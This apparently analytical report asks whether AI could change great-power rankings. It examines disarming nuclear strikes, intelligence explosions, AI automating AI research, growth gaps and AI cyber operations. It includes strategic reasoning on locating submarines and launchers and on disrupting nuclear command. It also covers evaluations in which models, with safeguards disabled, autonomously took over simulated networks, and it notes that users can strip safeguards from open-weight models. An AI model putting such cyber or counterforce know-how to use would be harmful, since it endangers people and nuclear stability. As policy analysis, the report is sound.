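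Other writers expect much more from AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive even against a nuclear power, because improved sensors would locate that country's submarines and mobile launchers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the ocean "transparent", pinpoint every mobile launcher, or produce a missile defence that stops any retaliation. These predictions depend mostly on inventions that a superintelligence might make, whereas Lieber and Press extrapolate from existing equipment.

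Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They accept that AI will help an attacker find the weapons, but the attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at once, on the first attempt, without ever having tested the whole plan.

### How close to perfect an attack would have to be

Suppose a state has 200 missile launchers and an attacker has a probability p of destroying each one. On average, 200 × (1 − p) launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none survives is p^200.

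| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 95% | 10 | 0.0035% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.65% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 launchers, which would be extremely good by ordinary military standards, ten would still survive on average. To have even a 50% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker would need about a 99.65% chance against each one, assuming the outcomes are independent.

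Lieber and Press worry about silos because of the same arithmetic. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying its target, firing one at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. If the shots were independent, two warheads per silo would raise the chance to 99%, and three to 99.9%. Press notes that planners used to avoid sending more than two missile warheads at a target, because the first explosions could destroy the later arrivals, but that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. Destroying all 200 silos is therefore conceivable in theory, though it would take 600 warheads and would fail if the defender launched its missiles before the warheads arrived.

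Missile defence would also help an attacker. Suppose each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the attacker's defences stop 80% of them. A launcher that faces a 95% chance of destruction then has a 1% chance of getting a warhead through. On average, two of the 200 warheads would get through, and there would be a 13% chance that none did.

#### When failures are shared

The independence assumption may make the defender look safer than it is. For example, the launchers might wait in their garages for an order to disperse, and the attacker might have an even chance of breaking the network that carries the order. The attacker would destroy all 200 launchers if the network broke, and would have a 90% chance of destroying each one if the network held and the launchers dispersed. Each launcher would still have a 95% chance of being destroyed overall, and ten would still survive on average, but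 the chance that none survives would rise from 0.0035% to about 50%.

A shared weakness can also ruin the attacker. Suppose its plan depends on one AI tracking system that has a 95% chance of finding all 200 launchers and a 5% chance of being fooled by decoys and finding none. An average of ten launchers would again survive, but the attacker would have a 5% chance of facing all 200. Both sides should therefore worry less about the average number of survivors than about whether one fault could disable their own force or plan.

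#### How much retaliation is enough

Experts disagree about how many surviving weapons a state needs to deter an attack. Many academic theorists think that even a small chance of losing a few cities will deter almost any leader. China long relied on a small, vulnerable arsenal and regarded assured retaliation as unnecessary, though Press observes that it changed its approach as it became more powerful. The American government has instead favoured a strategy called damage limitation. Its reasoning is that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so destroying 90% of a rival's weapons is worth a lot even if the rest get through.

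This disagreement affects what counts as a change of rank. If a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, AI would have to make an attack almost perfect before China or the United States lost much bargaining power. If the damage-limitation view is right, each improvement gives the stronger side some extra leverage in a crisis. The first view seems closer to how leaders would behave in most disputes, since few political aims would be worth losing even two cities.

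### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so hunters rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are quieter than much of the ocean around them. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other. One submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic for an attacker.

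Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why searching for submarines is difficult. An algorithm that listens for them must repeatedly decide whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000, its operators must investigate ten false alarms an hour. A less sensitive algorithm raises fewer false alarms but misses more submarines.

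Submarines are also harder to find because they move. In the time T that a searcher with a perfect sensor needs to sweep an area once, it will find any stationary submarine there, but a moving one may enter water that the searcher has already checked. The standard formula for a random search gives the probability of detection after time t as 1 − e^(−t/T), which is 63% after T, 95% after 3T and 99.65% after nearly 6T. After detecting a submarine, the attacker also has to follow it until the attack.

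To search for missile submarines, AI could combine sonar with magnetic readings, satellite radar images and intercepted signals, and steer large numbers of underwater drones. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Warming oceans may also make them harder to find, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most areas.

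The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the Cold War. Daryl Press reports that the United States was at times tracking and trailing every Soviet missile submarine at sea, often without Moscow knowing. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Their case shows that a submarine force can become vulnerable without its owner noticing, but it is weak evidence about the quieter American fleet. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) makes this objection to Lieber and Press, arguing that they gave no technically valid basis for doubting that American submarines would survive.

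China's submarines are more exposed than America's, which can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. According to Stefanick, China and Russia keep theirs in protected waters near home, called bastions, where aircraft, ships, mines and fixed sensors can threaten any hunter. A bastion is a smaller area to search, but searching it is much more dangerous. The United States also has fewer attack submarines, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. China is expanding and modernising its fleet. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, called this arguably the most consequential growth in undersea power since the Cold War.

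#### If research ran ten times faster

Forecasts of 20 years or more assume that science will advance at roughly its past speed. OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *AI and International Security*. They imagine that AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's progress. The US Navy is building 12 Columbia-class missile submarines, which it expects to use for decades. Before the last of them made its first patrol, sensing science would already be 50 years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be at the end of that submarine's life.

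The example shows that a 20-year forecast is not a guarantee, but submarines might still not become easy to find, because even a hundred years of research may run into physical limits. Pruet and colleagues mention that AI may help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when they wrote. A submarine's magnetic field also weakens with roughly the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would have only about ten times the range, and natural magnetic noise would reduce even that. A navy that found a new way to detect submarines would still have to build and place the sensors, and its rival could use AI to make submarines quieter or decoys more convincing.

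### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. American forces had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. AI is better suited to finding these launchers than to finding submarines, because satellites and aircraft already collect more images and signals than analysts can study, and many of the images needed to train a model already exist.

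Speed matters as much as accuracy. Twenty minutes after a satellite sees a truck, the truck could be anywhere within ten kilometres if it drives at 30 kilometres an hour. That is an area of about 310 square kilometres if it can go in any direction. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 20 square kilometres. But the area grows with the square of both the delay and the truck's speed, so doubling the truck's speed would quadruple the area.

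Lalwani lists other simple countermeasures, such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also attack satellites to create gaps in coverage, although this would be very provocative. A state doesn't need the best AI to do any of this. The attacker, meanwhile, has to know where every launcher is at the same moment and be sure that none is a decoy.

Mobile launchers are probably the part of China's deterrent that AI could weaken soonest. Better analysis of existing images could help find them with little new hardware, and Beijing might not notice the improvement. An attacker would still face China's silos and submarines.

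### Missile defence

A defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. The success of Israel's Iron Dome against short-range rockets is a poor guide to how well such a defence would work, because Iron Dome protects small areas from much slower weapons. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

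AI could predict flight paths more quickly, help design lighter interceptors and distinguish warheads from decoys. The last task is the hardest, because training a model requires reliable examples of an enemy's decoys, which the enemy has good reason to hide. The enemy could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the training data.

The newest argument for an effective defence is about cost. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have always been prevented more by cost than by physical limits, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. He compares costs as Nitze did for missile defence in the 1980s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's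 price to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender.

In that example, the interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts a tenfold cut. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the defence would still spend more than the attacker if it needed two interceptors for each missile or had to shoot at cheap decoys. Even a tenfold cut is uncertain. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up about 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to about 30% to 50% of their present level. Any further savings would have to come from cheaper parts and factory work, which Pimpale expects to some extent.

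Pimpale's argument still matters because a large lead in AI could let one side build much faster than the other. The slower side would then find it harder to afford the usual response to missile defences, which is to build more missiles and decoys. But it could also bypass those defences altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worries about American defences. Fearon points out that a country unable to stop drug smuggling would also struggle to guarantee that nobody smuggles in a nuclear device.

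### Disrupting command networks

A government that can't send an order to its forces may be unable to retaliate even if its weapons survive. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command networks, though he finds it hard to judge how well the defences would hold. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and the calculation above shows how much one shared failure could matter.

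States have prepared for a failure of nuclear command for decades. American nuclear command consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

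A cyberattack would also be hard to rely on. An attacker can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a copy is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. Fearon adds that a cyberattack would usually disable a network only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the defender repaired it. Defenders can disconnect important systems from outside networks and use AI to find their own weaknesses first. Cyber operations are therefore more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it, but a delay could make the rest of an attack easier.

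### How the capability does on the four tests

A state that could reliably disarm its rival would gain a large enough advantage to end the rival's standing as a great power.

The biggest obstacle is converting AI capabilities into a strike that would disarm a rival. The attacker would have to solve several problems at once, because it would need different methods for missiles in silos, on trucks and on submarines. Its leaders would also have to trust the result without a full test. Lalwani asks how a president would respond if told that an AI system was 100% certain of the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. A president who acted on that claim would risk a nuclear attack on American cities by relying on software that nobody had used for that purpose.

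How long a rival would remain vulnerable depends on whether the attacker gains the ability faster than the defender adapts. If research ran ten times faster, the current American lead of about six months would equal about five years of progress at the ordinary pace. But building sensors or interceptors in large numbers could take years, and the rival would see much of the construction. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could create a dangerous period, especially if the advantage came from software that used existing sensors. They expect armed forces and governments to adapt more slowly than the technology advances.

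Defenders have many possible countermeasures, some of them cheap. Their cost could become a problem if AI greatly lowered prices for only one side, as Pimpale fears, or if progress was too quick for the other side to respond. Otherwise the defender has the easier task, because only a few of its weapons need to survive.

On present evidence, AI is unlikely to give either the United States or China a reliable disarming strike in the next decade or so, unless a very fast jump in AI also produces usable equipment before the other side can react. American submarines are harder to find than Chinese ones, so an American lead in AI would be a greater threat to China's ability to retaliate than a Chinese lead would be to America's. Smaller nuclear states such as North Korea face the greatest risk.

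### Why leaders may fear the loss before it is possible

Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that leaders have to act on what they believe about their rival, and that they may overestimate what AI can do. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible but argue that the fear of one could still provoke a preventive attack.

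Such fear would be reasonable. The Soviet Union failed to notice when its submarines became easy to follow, and Chinese planners know that history. If the United States got better at analysing satellite images, Chinese satellites could not see the change. Submarines also take many years to build and then serve for decades, so governments have to worry now about sensors that may not exist until the 2050s.

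A frightened government could build more warheads, prepare to launch as soon as its sensors reported an attack, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These steps would make its deterrent harder to destroy but increase the danger of an accidental nuclear war. The government might also threaten or sabotage the rival's AI projects. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

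Lalwani therefore advises governments to describe the AI race carefully, because talk of being the first to build a wonder weapon can make nuclear competition worse. When an American president says that "whoever wins AI wins", Chinese planners have to consider whether he thinks winning includes removing China's ability to retaliate.

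## Could automated research let one state outgrow the others?

A state could also rise by growing much faster than its rivals, without threatening their nuclear weapons. AI might make this possible in three steps. First, AI systems would take over designing better AI systems, so AI would improve faster. Better AI would then speed up research in other fields, such as energy and materials. Finally, AI would run robots and factories that build more robots and factories, so a country's output would no longer depend on how many people it has.

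Faster progress in AI would not guarantee faster economic growth. A country with advanced AI could still grow slowly if clinical trials delayed its new drugs and a shortage of power stations delayed its new factories. There is also much better evidence that AI could speed up AI research than that it could speed up the building of robots and factories.

### How AI research could feed on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper focuses on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips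 usually take years of new manufacturing.

Suppose AI can do everything that an AI company's researchers do. Each software improvement then lets the company run more or cleverer artificial researchers on the same chips, and these researchers improve the software further. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that a language model produces) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level models will cost no more to run than current ones.

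Against this, good ideas become harder to find. AI companies have already taken many of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Growth economists combine the two forces in one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, E is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some duplicate each other's work. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to software quality, so A can replace E. The software's growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

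If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Progress is steady if r is exactly one and slows down if r is smaller. (Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for 1 + λ − β instead. His threshold is also one, but his values are not comparable with other people's.)

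Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from earlier research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. The value of r shows whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

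### Whether progress would accelerate

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central figures of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these figures include values below one.

Tadepalli compares two recent trends. The efficiency of AI models (the useful work they do with a given amount of computing) has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. Tadepalli estimates the ratio of the two growth rates at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

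Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Otherwise, even a million copies of a model that can't choose a promising experiment will have to wait for a human to choose one. Tadepalli estimates the pace from the length of task that models complete successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling lets AI do roughly 60% of the research work that only people could do before. On these figures, AI is taking over tasks about three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires, though the range is again wide.

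Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only draw on the range of published estimates. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, and measurements of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest efficiency gains (the top fifth) and in none of those with the slowest.

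The estimates could also be biased. Chan and colleagues point out that they come from years in which companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more computing power. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. It is also uncertain whether small experiments are a good enough guide to what works in large models. If they aren't, a shortage of chips could stop the feedback even with millions of artificial researchers. So the data don't yet show whether r is above one.

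Simple equations with r above one predict infinite progress by a certain date, which nobody expects to happen. Ord shows that even in the mathematics, this result requires the generation time, the time from one AI system to its successor, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. If training time can't become much shorter, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it wouldn't become infinite.

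Generation time also affects how much a lead matters. A laboratory six months ahead is two generations ahead if each generation takes three months, and six if each takes one month. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude and people collaborated more equally on most of the rest, and Claude did none of the work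 fully autonomously.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. OpenAI says its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

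These figures measure activity, and a laboratory can write much more code without making much more progress. The best evidence on progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI.

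The finding is less secure than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

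Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster workers still have to wait for chips and training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic had suggested that they would have to work much faster than that.

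AI has probably made research at one leading company about twice as fast, which is a large effect given that AI led almost none of the work in February. The speedup is still far short of the tenfold acceleration in the example above, and people remain involved in the research.

### From better AI to faster science

AI can test a change to a computer program in seconds, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three years for analysis and design and seven for clinical trials. If AI made the analysis and design a hundred times faster, the drug would still take just over seven years. AI would have to shorten the trials, or pick drugs that are less likely to fail, to do much better.

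Expectations of how AI will affect scientific progress vary widely. Pruet and colleagues quote the chief executive of Microsoft, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science by producing better predictions from incorrect theories. Ancient astronomers, for example, could predict the planets' positions quite well while believing that everything went round the Earth, and better predictions gave them less reason to doubt that belief.

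In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at more than half, and think it could easily start in the next ten years. Their case relies on AI's total research effort growing far faster than the number of human researchers, which rises by only a few per cent a year. The argument is good for fields where progress is limited by thinking, such as mathematics and software, but weaker for fields that depend on slow experiments or expensive equipment.

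### From faster science to economic growth

In GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, more computing power lets AI perform more kinds of work, and some of the extra income pays for more chips. Pruet and colleagues report that world productivity would double in three years in this model if AGI needed a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. That is about 26% growth a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy today. The forecast depends heavily on how much computing AGI needs, which nobody knows. It also covers the world as a whole, and growth shared equally would not change the ranking of the great powers.

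Work that AI can't do would limit growth. Suppose AI does 80% of a country's work at almost no cost, and all the workers move to the remaining 20%. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise at most fivefold. That is growth of about 17% a year if it is spread over ten years, but only 4% a year over 40. The speed of adoption therefore matters as much as the eventual size of the gain.

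Robots could remove this limit if they took over the remaining work and built more robots, but this would take time. If robots, factories and the mines and power stations that serve them took two years to produce a second set of everything, the economy could not double much faster than every two years, however intelligent the AI was. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that AI was progressing more slowly on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and that people often controlled the robots remotely in impressive demonstrations.

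The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that such an extraordinary prediction needs strong evidence, and that bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas all count against it. He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources that go into it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in their ratings.

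The chess example is less damaging than it looks, because a steady gain in ratings can turn an even contest into one that is hopeless for the weaker side. The estimates of r also account for ideas getting harder to find, but they are too close to one to refute Thorstad, and his point about bottlenecks applies more strongly to factories than to software. The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, which his critique made seem less likely, but it isn't evidence that AI can cause explosive economic growth.

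So far, the effect outside the laboratories has been much smaller. AI has not yet made any large economy grow at anything like the rates in these models. Negele and colleagues found early evidence from offices inconclusive, because some surveys suggested higher productivity and others almost no effect, partly because companies' data were too disorganised for AI to use. The gains may still grow, since businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity, but a country can have the world's best AI for some time before its economy grows much faster.

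### How large a growth gap would change the order

If two economies start at the same size and grow at steady rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio of the first to the second after t years is e^((g₁ − g₂)t). If g₁ is higher, the first economy becomes twice the size of the second after ln 2/(g₁ − g₂) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

| Gap in growth rates | Years to reach two to one | Years to reach ten to one |
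|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 69 | 230 |
| 3 percentage points | 23 | 77 |
| 10 percentage points | 7 | 23 |
| 30 percentage points | 2.3 | 7.7 |

A gap of one percentage point in annual growth is large by the standards of rich countries, yet it would take about 70 years to make one of two equal economies twice the size of the other. With a gap of ten points, the ranking could change within a few years. Lind puts China's price-adjusted GDP at 130% of America's. If the United States grew ten points faster from there, it would regain first place in less than three years. China would fall below the middle range for past great powers after about seven and a half years on Beckley's measure and 20 years on GDP.

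#### When the rival follows a few months behind

The table assumes that the gap lasts, but a rival that adopts the same technology will start growing faster too. If the rival follows the same path six months later, the leader is ahead only by six months of growth, which is about 5% for an economy growing by 10% a year. The leader's economy would have to double every six months to be twice as large as its rival's.

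Accelerating growth could eventually make even a short delay matter. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. For example, two economies might each double in four years, then in two years, one year, six months and three months, with one economy six months behind the other. After four years, the leader would be only 9% larger than its rival. After seven and a half years, it would be twice as large, and three months later almost three times as large.

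Such growth can't continue for long, and the rival would catch up again once the leader slowed down. Unless the leader had done something lasting with its advantage by then, the two countries might end up ranked much as they were before.

A longer delay would be more dangerous for the rival. If the United States put AI to work across its economy five years before China did, and grew ten percentage points a year faster during that time, its economy would grow by about 65% relative to China's. A delay that long would have to come from differences in chips, adoption or factories, because Chinese laboratories usually copy or match American models within a year.

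### Would ten times the computing power bring decisively faster discovery?

If AI becomes a country's main source of research, computing power becomes a national resource, as oil and steel have been. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a nation with ten times as much AI computing power as its adversary could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The United States currently has close to ten times as much as China.

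The equation for software progress gives a rough estimate of how much faster research goes with more effort. If progress depends on effort raised to the power λ, ten times the effort makes research ten times faster when λ is one, about three times faster when it is 0.5, and only twice as fast when it is 0.3. If OpenAI could run 20 million artificial researchers, as estimated, a country with a tenth of its computing power could run two million, and many problems won't divide into even that many useful parts.

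A tenfold advantage in computing power would matter most in AI research itself, because AI researchers run their experiments on the same scarce chips. It would also help with problems that scientists can study by simulation, but much less with work that has to wait for laboratories, clinical trials or construction. On present evidence, more computing power is likely to speed up discovery, but it is unknown whether the difference would be decisive. Pruet and colleagues say there are still very few measurements of how much AI accelerates science.

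One proposed measure is National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. This would be more informative than counting chips, since a country with efficient models can get more work from the same hardware. It would indicate how large an artificial workforce each country could run, but it would not measure how much of that workforce was doing research or whether anyone was using the results. A country that used most of its AI output for advertising would score as well as one that used the same amount to develop new materials.

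Pruet and colleagues also suggest measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the time a government would need to redirect computing power in an emergency. Suppose the United States had ten times China's computing power but could redirect only 10% of it within a month, while China could redirect 80% of its own. The American advantage in that month would shrink from 10:1 to 5:4.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring national AI power by a country's total computing power and number of frontier models, along with the share of each that the country controls itself. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing power through remote access, which would mean it controls about 80%. Clancy and Naugle stress that chips are useless without enough electricity, water and skilled workers, and that each of these takes a different amount of time to expand. A country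 could therefore have the most chips and still be unable to run them all.

### China's factories as a counterweight

China makes well over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States about a sixth. China also has about five times as many factory robots as the United States. If growth comes to depend on how quickly a country can build machines, these advantages could offset much of the American lead in AI.

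Suppose American companies get AI that can run a general-purpose robot in January, and Chinese companies get it in July. If the United States builds 100,000 robots a month and China builds 300,000, China will have just as many by the end of September, three months after getting the AI, and more from then on.

China could also slow American production. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's control over critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, all of which robot makers need. Rhodium Group judges that only China has a credible path to supplying nearly everything itself, from raw materials to finished devices. Beijing is also pressing companies to use AI, with a vague target of 70% adoption in key areas by 2027.

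China's manufacturing advantage has limits. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, and running millions of robots might require a lot of it. Rhodium Group argues that Chinese manufacturers depend on foreign markets, and that the United States and its allies could match China's scale if they combined their demand and production. A superintelligence might also invent production methods that left existing factories with little value, but it would have to use existing factories to build the first new ones, and China has more of them.

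### Applying the four tests

Automated research could benefit a state more than almost any other use of AI, because faster economic growth eventually funds every other kind of power. A lasting gap of ten percentage points in growth rates would be enough to swap first and second place, and if it lasted longer, the slower state could cease to be a great power. So far, though, the evidence is limited to AI research running about twice as fast at one company.

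The biggest obstacle is turning better AI into discoveries, discoveries into products, and products into national output, because a country may lose time at every stage. The United States is stronger at the beginning of this process and China at the end.

The advantage might not last long enough either. A lead of six or seven months would produce only a small difference in GDP unless growth became extraordinarily fast. An intelligence explosion could make the same lead much more valuable, especially if it gave American laboratories methods that Chinese laboratories could not copy or lacked the chips to use.

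The rival's best response is to adopt the same technology, which costs much less than inventing it. The rival could also withhold materials or attack data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Clancy and Naugle point out that Iran has already targeted data centres with drones.

Automated research could therefore plausibly change how great powers rank, but an American lead in it is unlikely to end China's status as one within the next decade. That would probably take an intelligence explosion, robots that could rapidly build more robots, and a Chinese lag much longer than the present gap between the two countries' models.

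## Cyber operations, autonomous forces and intelligence analysis

AI already helps people break into computer networks, fly drones and search through intelligence, so there is much more direct evidence about these uses than about disarming strikes or explosive economic growth. Progress has been fast, especially in cyber operations, but rivals have copied or countered most advances within months.

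### Cyber operations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models from that spring beat the trend, and did so well on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that the test could no longer measure them properly.

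AISI also tests whether models can attack a whole simulated network without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to get through a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The better of the two typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

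A well-run government network would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which nobody was defending during the test. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But the centre thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

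At $168 each, 10,000 attacks would cost less than $2 million, so a country with a tenth of America's computing power could run a great many of them if it had a model this good. America's lead in chips therefore matters less in cyber operations than in AI research, and the quality of the model matters more.

#### How long a cyber lead lasts

The four-to-seven-month gap mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of that size lets the leader's models do tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Even that could be the difference between always failing and always succeeding against a particular network, as it was for the OpenAI models in December.

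Chinese models are still clearly behind American ones at cyberattacks. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model a month earlier, had reached only step 11. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. A cyber capability that only American companies have today may be available to every government, and to criminals, within a year.

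#### Restricting and delaying models

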